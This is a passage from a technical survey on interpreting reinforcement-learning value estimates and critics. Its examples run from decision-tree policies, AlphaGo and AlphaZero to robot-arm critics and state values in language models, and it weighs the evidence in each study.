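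The trees also varied in how well they played. Silva and colleagues first trained a smooth version of a tree, which blends its branches, and then converted it into one with yes-or-no branches that a person can follow. In cart pole, the converted tree scored 499.5 out of 500. In lunar lander, the smooth tree scored 97.9 and the neural network 87.7, but the converted tree scored −88. A person could easily read the converted lunar lander tree, but it describes an agent that crashes.

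Because studies with participants are expensive, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues propose measures of interpretability that don't need them in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). They rewrite every policy as a plain Python program with each arithmetic step written out. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the work of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it.

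They applied this to about 40,000 policies, which they had trained to imitate neural networks in control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Measured by time, trees were easier to read than networks, which agrees with earlier studies of people. Measured by size, a network could be easier to read than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the program has to contain every path through the tree even though a single decision uses only one. No type of policy was best in every task. A small network gave the best balance of readability and reward in lunar lander, and a tree did so in Pong. None of the small policies could solve the Atari game Seaquest, whose states have 180 numbers.

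Kohler and colleagues also criticise untested claims in earlier work. For example, *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* proves that small trees can solve certain mazes, but Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable. Calculating the weighted sums at their branches takes more work than checking one feature. The same question applies to the new measures, because a computer's running time doesn't depend on whether a person knows what the variables mean.

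In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) turn an Atari agent's screen into 16 numbers and fit simple models, including decision trees, to imitate the agent's choices. One branch of their tree for Ms. Pac-Man tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. A person can follow the tree to "action 7" without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

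In Qian and Zhao's study, participants use the simple models to work out the agent's action in selected states. They also watch clips of the original agent and the imitation, then rate how much they trust each. Qian and Zhao conclude that the method substantially improves people's understanding. However, working out an action from a tree tests whether people can follow the tree. It shows that they understand the original agent only where the tree and the agent choose the same action. For Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and Zhao built the models from 36 states on the boundaries between actions, so a separate test is needed of how well the models match the agent in other states.

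Values can help produce a readable policy. One of the methods Kohler and colleagues use to train a decision tree to copy an agent gives more weight to states where the value is far above the Q-value of the worst action. HIGHLIGHTS uses a similar measure to pick scenes. Training therefore prioritizes copying the decisions where a mistake would lose the most reward. The method needs Q-values, so it doesn't work with a PPO agent, whose critic estimates only V.

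None of these studies compared people who saw an agent's values with people who saw a readable policy for the same agent, using the same questions for both groups. So the claim that values are easier to understand than policies has not been tested directly. In a fair test, both groups would predict the agent's actions in new states, rank its priorities and say what it would do if a reward changed. The policy group would probably be better at predicting actions, since a decision tree gives the action directly. The value group might be better at ranking priorities, provided its display showed the differences between actions.

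### Confidence in a wrong account

People's ratings of their own confidence and satisfaction are a poor guide to what they have learned. In Septon and colleagues' driving study, the bars made people more accurate but no more confident or satisfied. Average confidence was above the middle of the scale in every group, including the one in which only 18% ranked the priorities of "Fast and Furious" correctly. In Pac-Man, the three groups with bars, decisive scenes or both gave mean satisfaction ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for clips of random scenes. The groups with bars were clearly more accurate than the group that saw decisive scenes without bars, but no more satisfied.

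The same gap can hide a mistake. One Pac-Man participant wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills", because that part of the graph was the largest and the part for ghosts was small. Reading the graph this way gives the right answer for an agent that prefers pills but suggests the wrong one for the agent that hunts ghosts. The bars are equally clear in both cases, so the reader can't tell from the display when the answer is wrong.

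A bar chart also looks complete, because every bar has a familiar name and the bars add up to exactly the number a Q-learning agent uses to choose its action. A reader has no reason to suspect that each bar is calculated for a different future, as in HRA, or that the bars describe an agent that still makes random moves. The bars still add up correctly in both cases, so the only way to find these errors is to run the agent and compare the rewards it collects with the rewards the bars predict.

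The reward names are another source of error, because a decomposition can divide a value only among the rewards the designer has listed. CoinRun has a single reward, for getting the coin, so its decomposition would be one bar labelled "coin". In ordinary levels the bar would rise as the agent approached the coin, and viewers would reasonably conclude that the agent was trying to get it. The bar would still have been labelled "coin" for the agent that ran past the coin when Koch and colleagues moved it.

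## Values observed in board games, video games and robots

People also read values by watching them while an agent plays a match or carries out a task. This method doesn't change the state or the network, so it can't isolate what produced a value as counterfactual tests can. Its advantage is that a value is a forecast, and the reader can compare it with the outcome when the game or task ends.

### AlphaGo's estimate in the fourth game

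In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround more of it than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade, and won the first three. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) writes that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Commentators then saw Lee play a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo reply with a mistake at move 79. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

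AlphaGo's value network estimates its chance of winning from a given position. NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's posts from the day of that win. He first wrote that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and realised its mistake only at move 87. He then explained that he meant only the value network's output, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87".

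AlphaGo's win estimate fell eight moves after the error, and AlphaGo had made three more moves of its own in between. Someone watching only the win estimate would have looked for the mistake in the wrong part of the game.

A sudden drop like this is a large temporal-difference error, the usual sign of a surprise. But Go has no dice or hidden cards, so everything needed to judge the position was already on the board at move 79. The drop came either from replies by Lee to which the network had given low probability or from an error in its estimate of the position, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

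The network's output also doesn't explain AlphaGo's bad move. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond, a professional who had commentated on the match, reviewed the game and became convinced that move 78 didn't work. It had still led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake, and senior members of the DeepMind team were trying to understand why, even though they could read the network's output move by move.

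If Redmond was right, AlphaGo had a good reply, so an estimate of 70% could have been reasonable just before it chose move 79 and far too high just after. The figures Hassabis gave don't distinguish between these two moments. DeepMind later published commentaries on all five games. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016), they combine AlphaGo's real-time assessments with analysis by three professional players. The professionals were needed because a win estimate indicates who is ahead but doesn't include the sequence of moves that would prove it.

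### What it takes to check a forecast

A player with a 70% chance of winning still loses three games in ten, so AlphaGo's loss does not show that the 70% was wrong. The critic should be checked for calibration, which means that the agent wins from about 70% of the positions the critic rates at 70%, and likewise for every other figure.

Checking whether value estimates are calibrated takes many games. If the true win rate is 70%, the rate observed in 100 games will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the rate observed in five games by about 20. An analyst can't count each position in a game separately, because they all share one result. A five-game match can expose a strange estimate, as the fourth game did, but it can't show whether AlphaGo's estimates were calibrated.

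Even with enough games, the analyst has to know what the number forecasts, and there are several traps here.

A learned value depends partly on the opponent the agent faced in training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned entirely by playing against itself, so its value estimates forecast the result of a game between two equally strong players who make the same kinds of mistakes. It will win more often than forecast against a weak player, and may win less often against someone who finds moves it never meets in self-play. In both cases the estimates would look miscalibrated, even though they had not changed.

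Draws also make values harder to interpret. In chess, an expected score of 50% can mean a certain draw or an equal chance of winning and losing, and the difference matters to a player choosing between a safe line and a gamble.

Because of discounting, the CoinRun agent's value also falls with the distance to the coin. This is why the value was 95% just before the false coin raised it, even though the agent failed fewer than 1% of levels. The value should therefore be compared with the discounted return rather than the success rate. The 10,000 recorded Crafter episodes would allow this comparison on a large scale, because the rewards that followed each state are known.

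AlphaZero's training comes close to having a built-in check on its value estimates. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program resigns a training game once its estimated expected score is 5% or less. This saves time, but if the estimate is too low, a playable position is recorded as a loss and the network learns from it. In a fifth of the games, the rule is turned off and play continues to the end. Counting how often the side that would have resigned wins or draws these games would show whether its expected score really was that low.

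### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's value

Calibration concerns whether a value is right. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know what it consists of, in terms a chess player would recognise.

AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 layers. Two small output networks use the last layer's output. One gives a probability for each move, and the other gives the position's value, which it is trained to predict from the results of self-play games. A search procedure uses both outputs to look ahead, with 800 simulations per move during training. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, using copies saved throughout a million training steps.

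They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation adds up human-designed scores for features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including one for whether a player still has both bishops.

To relate concepts to the value, they fitted a weighted sum:

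value ≈ w₀ + w₁ × concept₁ + w₂ × concept₂ + …

McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's values from differences in piece counts and from Stockfish's broader concepts, and repeated this for copies of the network from different points in training. Early in training, the value depended mostly on material. King safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late. Beginners at chess also count pieces before they worry about exposed kings, but the study found notable differences between AlphaZero's development and the history of human play.

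The weights can be used to predict the network's output, but they don't show how the network computes it. Suppose that a network adds 0.06 for each pawn's worth of extra material and 0.02 for each unit of extra mobility, and that a player who is a pawn up usually has one more unit of mobility as well. A weighted sum that includes both concepts can recover 0.06 and 0.02, but one that includes only material will give it a weight of 0.08. The weight of material therefore depends on which other concepts the analyst listed, and, as with the coin and the wall, the influence of a concept that nobody thought of will be included in the weights of the listed concepts that correlate with it.

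McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's activations, using positions from 100,000 human games. Each probe was a weighted sum of a limited number of activations, and they trained one to predict each concept at each layer and each stage of the network's training. They scored the probes by r², the share of a concept's variation across positions that the prediction captures. An r² of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

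Stockfish's total score is the concept on the list closest to a conventional program's own state value. At first, probes could hardly predict it. Their accuracy began to climb after about 16,000 training steps, passed 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 and levelled off at about 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the agent's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. The test positions stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from changes in the network, not in the games it was playing. A second training run gave similar results.

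These numbers are evidence that the network holds a good deal of information that human experts would call chess knowledge, and that it learned this without seeing a human game. They don't show that the value depends on that information, because the probes measure only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues say. They also explain why testing for dependence is difficult in chess. If a queen can't move because it is shielding its king, an experimenter can't free it to move without also changing whether the king is in check, among other things. The experimenter could alter the network's activations instead, but this might push the network into a state that no real position produces.

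For some concepts, the probes worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones. In well-trained networks, this was true of threats and the difference in piece counts. The network may use these concepts to compute something else and then discard them, or it may keep them in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Someone who probed only the final layer, next to the value, might wrongly conclude that a strong chess program doesn't track piece counts.

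#### When two evaluations disagree

The errors may be the most informative part of the study. McGrath and colleagues picked out the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the prediction was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

Many of these positions were halfway through an exchange of queens, so Stockfish's evaluation isn't the blunder it seems to be, given how much a queen is worth. Stockfish's search automatically looks further ahead during exchanges, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for captures that are about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for them. The two evaluations can therefore differ seriously about who is winning, even though the programs might well agree once both had searched.

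This was also the first combination of concept, layer and training stage that the researchers tried, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by searching through hundreds of combinations. However, the sample is still only a dozen positions.

The value of the current position can't explain a move either, because the program chooses by comparing positions further ahead. McGrath and colleagues say they set out to study the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play and left its calculations for later. They mention a program, DecodeChess, that instead counts a concept as relevant only if an extensive search shows that it affects the course of the game. This is much closer to what a chess player means by a reason for a move.

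### Value curves as measures of a robot's progress

A robot's progress is harder for an observer to judge than a chess program's. There is no final score until the task succeeds or fails, and a video of a robot arm hovering over a table can be hard to interpret. Developers therefore plot the critic's values over an episode to see whether the robot is getting closer to completing the task.

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, does this for a humanoid robot that erases a whiteboard and puts bread in a toaster. The robot loses 1 on every step until it finishes and 500 if it fails, with no discounting. Its values are therefore negative, and they have a handy interpretation:

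value ≈ −(steps left) − 500 × (chance of failure)

If a run goes as the critic predicts, the value rises by 1 on each step, because one fewer step remains. If the robot fumbles for 30 steps and ends up where it was, the curve stays flat during that time. A flat curve here means the robot has stalled, whereas in Crafter it meant the agent had little left to collect. The value alone still isn't enough to tell whether the robot is likely to take a long time or at risk of failing. A value of −150 could mean certain success in 150 steps, or 50 steps left with a 20% chance of failure.

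*ROVE* compares two critics on the same recorded episode of whiteboard erasing, which neither had trained on. The critic trained only on robot data overvalued partly erased boards. The other had also trained on videos of people doing the task, including their recoveries from mistakes. It gave those boards lower values, and its value curve followed the actual erasing more closely. *ROVE* attributes the difference to the robot episodes, which rarely include recoveries from incomplete states and so gave the first critic few examples of what follows such states.

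An overrated halfway point does real damage in training. Suppose that the robot starts 260 steps from a clean board, takes 60 steps to reach a half-erased one and needs 200 more to finish. With correct values of −260, −200 and 0, both stretches go exactly as expected and have an advantage of 0. Now let the critic rate the half-erased board at −20:

| Stretch | Advantage with correct values | Advantage with the half-erased board at −20 |
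|---|---|---|
| Start to half-erased | −60 − 200 + 260 = 0 | −60 − 20 + 260 = +180 |
| Half-erased to clean | −200 + 0 + 200 = 0 | −200 + 0 + 20 = −180 |

The robot would learn to wipe half the board and that finishing the job is a bad idea.

The evidence for the improvement is weak, though, because it comes from one episode and a judgement by eye that one curve fits better. The robot's success rate rose over three rounds of training, from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. But each round also added new data, so it's unclear from these figures how much the better values contributed.

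#### Optimistic values

Such a curve is also hard to turn into a forecast because *ROVE* trains its critic to estimate returns above the average. The training data include many clumsy episodes, so the average would understate what a competent robot could achieve from every state. Training therefore gives more weight to outcomes above the current estimate than to those below it. A setting called τ (tau) controls this weighting. At 0.5 the critic learns the average, and values closer to 1 make its estimates more optimistic.

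For example, suppose that half the episodes from some state succeed after 100 steps, for a return of −100, and half fail after 100 steps, for a return of −600. The average is −350. With τ = 0.9, the critic settles at the value v where

0.9 × (−100 − v) = 0.1 × (v + 600)

which gives v = −150. Someone who read −150 as an ordinary state value, and knew that the episodes lasted about 100 steps, would work out a 10% chance of failure. In the data it was 50%.

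The critic's optimism is deliberate, and it is reasonable for training, which aims to steer the robot towards the better outcomes. *ROVE* shows one episode in which the optimistic critic's value fell during a failed wipe and rose during the recovery. A critic trained on averages was noisier and distinguished the failure from the recovery less well. So a value can track progress well even if it forecasts the outcome badly. A viewer can't tell from the curve alone whether the developer wanted a measure of progress or a forecast.

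#### Values that include the human

In many of these projects, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. This makes the learned values even less reliable. If the robot is about to drop a slice of bread and the operator takes over and completes the task, the recording ends in success. A critic trained on that recording without accounting for the intervention would give a high value to nearly dropping the bread.

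*ROVE* avoids this by applying the 500 penalty at the point where the operator has recovered from the awkward handover and started to make progress. The states before that point, including the robot's near-failure, then count as failure, and the states after it count as ordinary progress towards success.

A penalty for takeovers makes the learned values harder to interpret, because people don't step in consistently. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators videos of 100 failed robot attempts, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. For both operators, more than half of the interventions shifted by over 10 frames (a third of a second) between viewings. For one of them, 13% shifted by more than three seconds. The robots in *GAINS* lose 1 on the step before each takeover, so their critics' predictions depend on the operator's habits as well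 as the robot's performance. A dip in the value curve may mean that the robot is in trouble, or only that a nervous operator tends to take over at that point.

Zhang and colleagues also observed overestimated values in this kind of training, especially on real robots, which kept returning to bad states even after repeated corrections. They list several likely causes, including the mismatch between the human's actions and those of the robot's policy, and the small amount of data relative to the number of updates. Their critic estimates a range of possible returns for each action, and during training the robot picks the action whose worse outcomes are least bad. An observer can learn more from a range than from a single number, because the range can show that a middling value is an average of success and failure.

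### Recognising success and choosing actions

A critic's values could rise when the robot succeeds and fall when it fails, yet still be useless for deciding what to do next. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot arm more thoroughly than anyone else discussed here, because they needed to choose which critic to put on the robot.

The arm had three tasks: insert a marker into a holder, place a nut on a peg, and press a rope into two clips. A policy learned to imitate human demonstrations and corrections, while a separate critic learned from all the data, including failures. When the critic was in use, the policy proposed 16 or 32 sequences of movements, each lasting 0.4 seconds, and the robot carried out the one with the highest Q-value. The critic's values therefore determined which actions the robot took, as values do in a search program.

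Testing each new critic on the robot takes a lot of time, so Ankile and colleagues tried to find a measurement on recorded episodes that would identify the best one in advance.

#### A score for telling successes from failures

The main measurement was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the fraction of all pairs of one successful and one failed episode in which the successful episode has the higher value, with ties counting as half. A critic that always gets the order right scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With 23 successes and 27 failures there are 621 pairs, so a score of 0.6 means that the critic orders about 373 of them correctly.

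AUROC uses only the order of the values, so it has nothing to do with calibration. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 80% of easy states and 20% of hard ones, and meets 50 of each:

| Critic | Value in easy states | Value in hard states | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, on average | 0.5 |
| Far too low | 0.09 | 0.08 | No | 0.8 |
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.8 |

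The first critic's forecasts come true half the time, as stated, but they are useless. The second critic's numbers would be alarming if taken literally, but it separates the states as well as the third does.

#### Perfect on the training episodes

Ankile and colleagues first calculated AUROC from the average value over the last quarter of each episode. They compared two stages in the training of one critic for the marker task, using the episodes it had trained on and two blocks of episodes that they had kept out of its training. In the table, the last row is a different test, explained below:

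| What the score measures | Training updates | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late values, training episodes | 125,000 to 150,000 | below 1 | 1.000 |
| Late values, first excluded block | 125,000 to 150,000 | 0.943 | 0.897 |
| Late values, second excluded block | 125,000 to 150,000 | 0.910 | 0.862 |
| Highest candidate Q-value, excluded block | 150,000 to 475,000 | 0.596 | 0.514 |

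After more training, the critic separated successes from failures perfectly on the episodes it had seen, but apparently less well than before on those it hadn't, which is the usual sign of memorisation. The evidence was inconclusive because the confidence intervals for the blocks overlapped, but both results dropped, and Ankile and colleagues kept the earlier version. A developer who plotted value curves only for the training episodes would have chosen the later version.

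Even the scores above 0.9 are only modest achievements. In the last quarter of an episode, the marker is usually either close to the holder or in the wrong place, and distinguishing these cases doesn't require much prediction.

#### Better values, no better choices

The second test was closer to how the critic is used. Ankile and colleagues tested a later critic for the same task on 50 excluded episodes, 23 of them successful. They had the policy propose 32 candidate actions and recorded the highest Q-value among them, which would determine the robot's action. Then they checked how well this value separated successes from failures.

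After training was extended from 150,000 to 475,000 updates, the score for the candidates fell from 0.596 to 0.514, barely above guessing. The average value at the start of the 23 successful episodes rose from 0.004 to 0.082, which on its own looks like progress because those episodes did succeed.

This fall is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.254 to +0.085, which is compatible with a large decline, no change or a slight improvement. The starting values rose with no sign of an improvement in the candidate scores. That rise is also ambiguous. If the values at the start of the failed episodes rose by as much, the critic's estimates had increased in general, whether or not the episode succeeded.

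A reader also cannot tell from 0.082 alone whether the critic was too pessimistic, because the correct value depends on the discount factor. In these experiments it ranged from 0.99 to 0.997 per step, with 15 steps a second. A success certain to come in 20 seconds is worth 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.41 with 0.997.

#### Why a good score can come with bad choices

The state value is the same for every action the robot might take next, so only differences between Q-values in the same state can guide its choice. AUROC mostly measures differences between states, a problem that more data wouldn't solve.

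Suppose two candidate actions have true success rates of 0.9 and 0.7 in an easy state, and 0.3 and 0.1 in a hard one. A critic estimates 0.80 and 0.82 for the first pair, and 0.20 and 0.22 for the second. These estimates clearly separate the easy state from the hard one, so the critic would do well on AUROC, but they rank the worse action higher in both states.

Ankile and colleagues point out that recorded episodes can't show what a robot's other possible actions would have led to, because the robot carried out only one action at each moment. They also warn against combining blocks of episodes with different success rates. A critic may score well on the combined data just by identifying which block each episode came from.

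They looked directly at how the critics' scores varied between candidates and found that the dependence on the action was weak or unstable. This fits their results on the robot. When they used a critic early in the marker task, the robot succeeded in 10 attempts where the policy alone had failed, but failed in 11 where the policy alone had succeeded.

The critics became useful in later rounds, once the robot had gathered more experience of its own. Choosing by Q-value then raised the success rate, mainly in the delicate insertion stage. The full system beat plain imitation by 34, 10 and 16 percentage points on the three tasks, but part of that lead came from choosing better practice situations, which was the main subject of the work.

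#### Only the robot could rank them

Ankile and colleagues also tried fitted-Q evaluation, which trains a new critic for each policy to estimate its return from recorded data. Over 16 earlier policies for the marker task, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the success rates measured on the robot, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This result is less promising when the policies are split by type. The correlation was −0.37 for the six trained by plain imitation and 1.00 for the four that used a critic, though four policies are very few.

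The method also helped little with close decisions. Among candidate critics for the nut task, its estimates ranged only from 0.487 to 0.503, and one critic that looked good by AUROC came last. Ankile and colleagues then tested three candidates on the robot, and each succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts. This doesn't prove that the three were equally good, since 36 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 58% to 83%.

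In the end, they set the training length so that the ratio of training updates to data was similar to that of earlier critics that had worked on the robot. They used the measurements on recorded episodes as a warning that a critic was getting worse, and relied on tests on the robot to find out which critic was better.

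## State values in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual way to describe this training. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the new token. The only reward comes at the end, and there is no discounting.

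If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a state is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, the value is 0.4 before the model writes anything. The value might rise to 0.7 after a good first step and drop to 0.1 after an arithmetic mistake. It would stay above 0 because the model could still notice the mistake and correct it.

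A PPO critic for a language model estimates this probability after every token, and is usually another network of about the same size as the model. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so a token's action value is the state value of the text with that token added. The advantage of the slip is therefore 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6, and a reader with an accurate critic could find the damaging step by looking for the drop in state value.

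When a language model acts in an environment, the state is whatever its prompt contains. The prompt for the text-game agent in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* contains the goal, the five most recent observations and actions, the current observation and a list of available actions. An observation from six steps ago can't affect the critic's estimate unless the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt.

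### Training without a critic

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrected is reinforced along with the rest of a correct answer.

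The group average estimates the value of only one state, the prompt. GRPO uses this estimate for one update and then discards it, as REINFORCE does with its returns, so the finished model has no critic to read. GRPO is attractive because training without a critic takes less memory and computation. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, estimate that PPO's critic roughly doubles both. However, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that recent training on long agent tasks uses critics again.

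In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) describe an analysis that requires a critic. They used PPO to train a small policy that picks one internal feature of a language model to amplify at each token. On multiple-choice questions, the critic assigned similar values to answers that this steering had corrected and answers it had made wrong. They concluded that value estimation was the weak point on this task, and they note that GRPO can't provide this diagnosis. However, their critic evaluates the steering policy, so its estimates are not the language model's own.

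A model trained with GRPO still has state values, because these depend only on the policy and the reward. Anyone who can run the model can estimate the value of a piece of text by having the model finish it many times and averaging the rewards.

### Critics that learn little more than the average

Chen and colleagues used this method to test critics. For their benchmark, they had a model answer problems that it solved between 10% and 80% of the time, and picked intermediate states at random from its answers. They ran 20 continuations from each state to get a reference value, then measured how far other estimates were from that value on average.

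In the first test, they froze a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained a PPO critic on its answers to about 1,000 maths problems. On problems the critic hadn't seen, its average error was 0.161 or 0.169, depending on a training setting. The group average, which assigns the same number to every state in every answer to a problem, had an error of 0.164. The critic's error fell only to 0.152 or 0.158 on problems it had trained on. Its estimates were nearly identical to the group average.

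They repeated the comparison with a model of 3 billion parameters on five kinds of problem:

| Estimate | Maths with many numbers | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average of 40 answers | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic, on problems it trained on | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
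| One continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Hista, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, compares the model's internal activations for a partial answer with those for other partial answers to the same problem. It then averages the final rewards of those other answers, giving more weight to the closest matches. Another of their methods, Numca, groups answers by the numbers that have appeared in them so far. It did best on number-heavy problems, with an error of 0.132, but was no better than the group average on science questions.

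The measured errors overstate the critics' true errors because the reference values are noisy. At a state with a true value of 0.5, the average of 20 continuations is typically off by about 0.09, so even a perfect critic would have an error of that size there. The PPO critic also beat the group average in all five areas, though only on problems it had trained on. Chen and colleagues' word for what happens to these critics, "degenerate", fairly describes how little they add, but the models were small and the policy was frozen.

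In the example above, a critic that has learned only the average would show 0.4 before the good step, after it and after the slip. A reader could tell from this how hard the problem is for the model, but not where the answer went wrong. Three continuations from a state gave a better estimate of its value than any other method in the table, so a reader who can run the model may not need a critic.

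### Predicting reward from the policy's own activations

Choi and colleagues looked for the state value inside the policy. They trained a linear regression probe on three things the model already computes while answering: its activations over the last part of the prompt, its activations over the last part of its reasoning, and its uncertainty about each token. The probe's target is the average reward of the model's *other* answers to the same prompt, so it learns to predict how well the model does on that prompt in general rather than whether this particular answer is right.

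The probe was tested on maths, coding, tool use and instruction following, with four models of up to 120 billion parameters. It was competitive with, and often more accurate than, a separate critic as large as the policy. But the probe had an advantage because it could use the activations and uncertainty from a complete answer, which the critic didn't receive.

Choi and colleagues then used the probe's prediction as the baseline in training. A baseline cancels out of the average update only if it doesn't depend on the action, which here is the whole answer. If the probe detects signs that an answer is correct and predicts 0.9, a correct answer gets an advantage of only 0.1, and training hardly reinforces it. They avoided this by sampling two answers to each prompt and computing the baseline for each from the activations of the other. On seven maths benchmarks, the model averaged 50.1 with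 this method, 40.7 when each answer supplied its own baseline, and 49.3 with PPO and a full critic.

As with the Pong probes, this result shows that the activations contain information about the model's chances of solving a problem, but not that an expectation of success affects what the model writes. A probe could learn from a problem's topic and wording alone that the model usually fails at geometry problems.

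### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a language model uses a piece of information by altering its activations, as the CoinRun team did when it removed the buzzsaw pattern. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models settle on which language to write in, also strengthens the activations along the direction it is testing. It compares the effect with that of a random change of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will alter what a model writes.

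Such tests can distinguish whether a model holds information from whether it uses it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) deals with messages whose writers want either recognition or an evaluation. On 60 messages that called for recognition, a small model gave it 65% of the time. When the experimenters amplified the direction their probe had found for that intent, the figure rose to 98%. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but at its normal strength it often didn't determine the response.

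Researchers have begun to look for state values in language models in the same way. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons", whose activity predicts the value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts the temporal-difference error at each step of reasoning. Activity in the dopamine neurons peaks when the model makes unexpected progress and dips when it makes an error. The paper uses the value neurons to predict the model's confidence before it answers and the dopamine neurons to guide a search through possible reasoning steps. Both applications show that the activity is informative, but they could work even if the model didn't use that activity to pick the next token.

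*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) describes a more direct test on models that choose moves on a map with reward tiles. The experimenters find a direction in the model's activations that separates good prospects from bad ones, and measure how far the activations shift along it when the model learns of a coming event. They then add or remove a multiple of this direction when the model chooses a move, count how often its action changes, and compare the results with those for random directions. Measuring the natural shift first is a good precaution because a model pushed far outside its usual range may act differently for reasons unrelated to value. Even if the action changes, the direction might represent something that usually accompanies expected reward, such as a general sense that the news is bad, rather than expected reward itself.

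### Good choices from a critic that is often wrong

The text-game agent did household tasks, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. It succeeded in 54.4% of games when it sampled a single action at each step, and in 70.4% when the critic rated the result of each candidate action in a copy of the game. Yet the same critic ranked only 57% of compared pairs of actions correctly.

Part of the explanation is that the answer key was noisy. The experimenters estimated each action's chance of success from only three continuations, and they counted only pairs whose estimates differed. If the true chances are 0.6 and 0.5, the better action gets the higher estimate 44% of the time and the lower one 25% of the time, and the rest are ties. Even a perfect critic would then agree with the answer key on only about 63% of the counted pairs.

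The critic's errors were also concentrated where they did little harm. In the half of pairs where its two values were closest, it was right 53% of the time, which is close to guessing, but many of those actions were probably about equally good. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of them correctly. A few decisions of this kind can determine the outcome of a game. If a task has three decisive steps and the agent gets each right 82% of the time, it succeeds in 55% of games. At 89% per step, it succeeds in 70%.

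Finally, the critic saw what each action revealed, whereas the policy had to choose before seeing it. When the experimenters deleted newly revealed objects from the observations, success fell to 59.1%. That is close to the 59.5% they got by taking any action that would immediately finish the task and otherwise following the majority vote. Much of the gain therefore came from seeing what an action would reveal, such as the contents of a cabinet, before deciding whether to take it. With a model that predicted the next observation instead of a copy of the game, success was still 66.4%.

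### A well-fitted critic for a failing model

Kim and colleagues trained one model to attempt a task, reflect on the attempt, and edit a list of tips for its next attempt. In one version of the training, PPO gave all these outputs credit for the reward of the next attempt. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, this version's test reward rose to 0.66 before its training reward fell below 0.05. On two benchmarks of longer tasks, its test reward dropped from 0.21 and 0.08 to almost zero. Late in each run, after the reward had collapsed, the critic's explained variance was still above 0.95.

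Explained variance measures how closely a critic's estimates follow the targets it trains on:

1 − variance of (target − estimate) / variance of target

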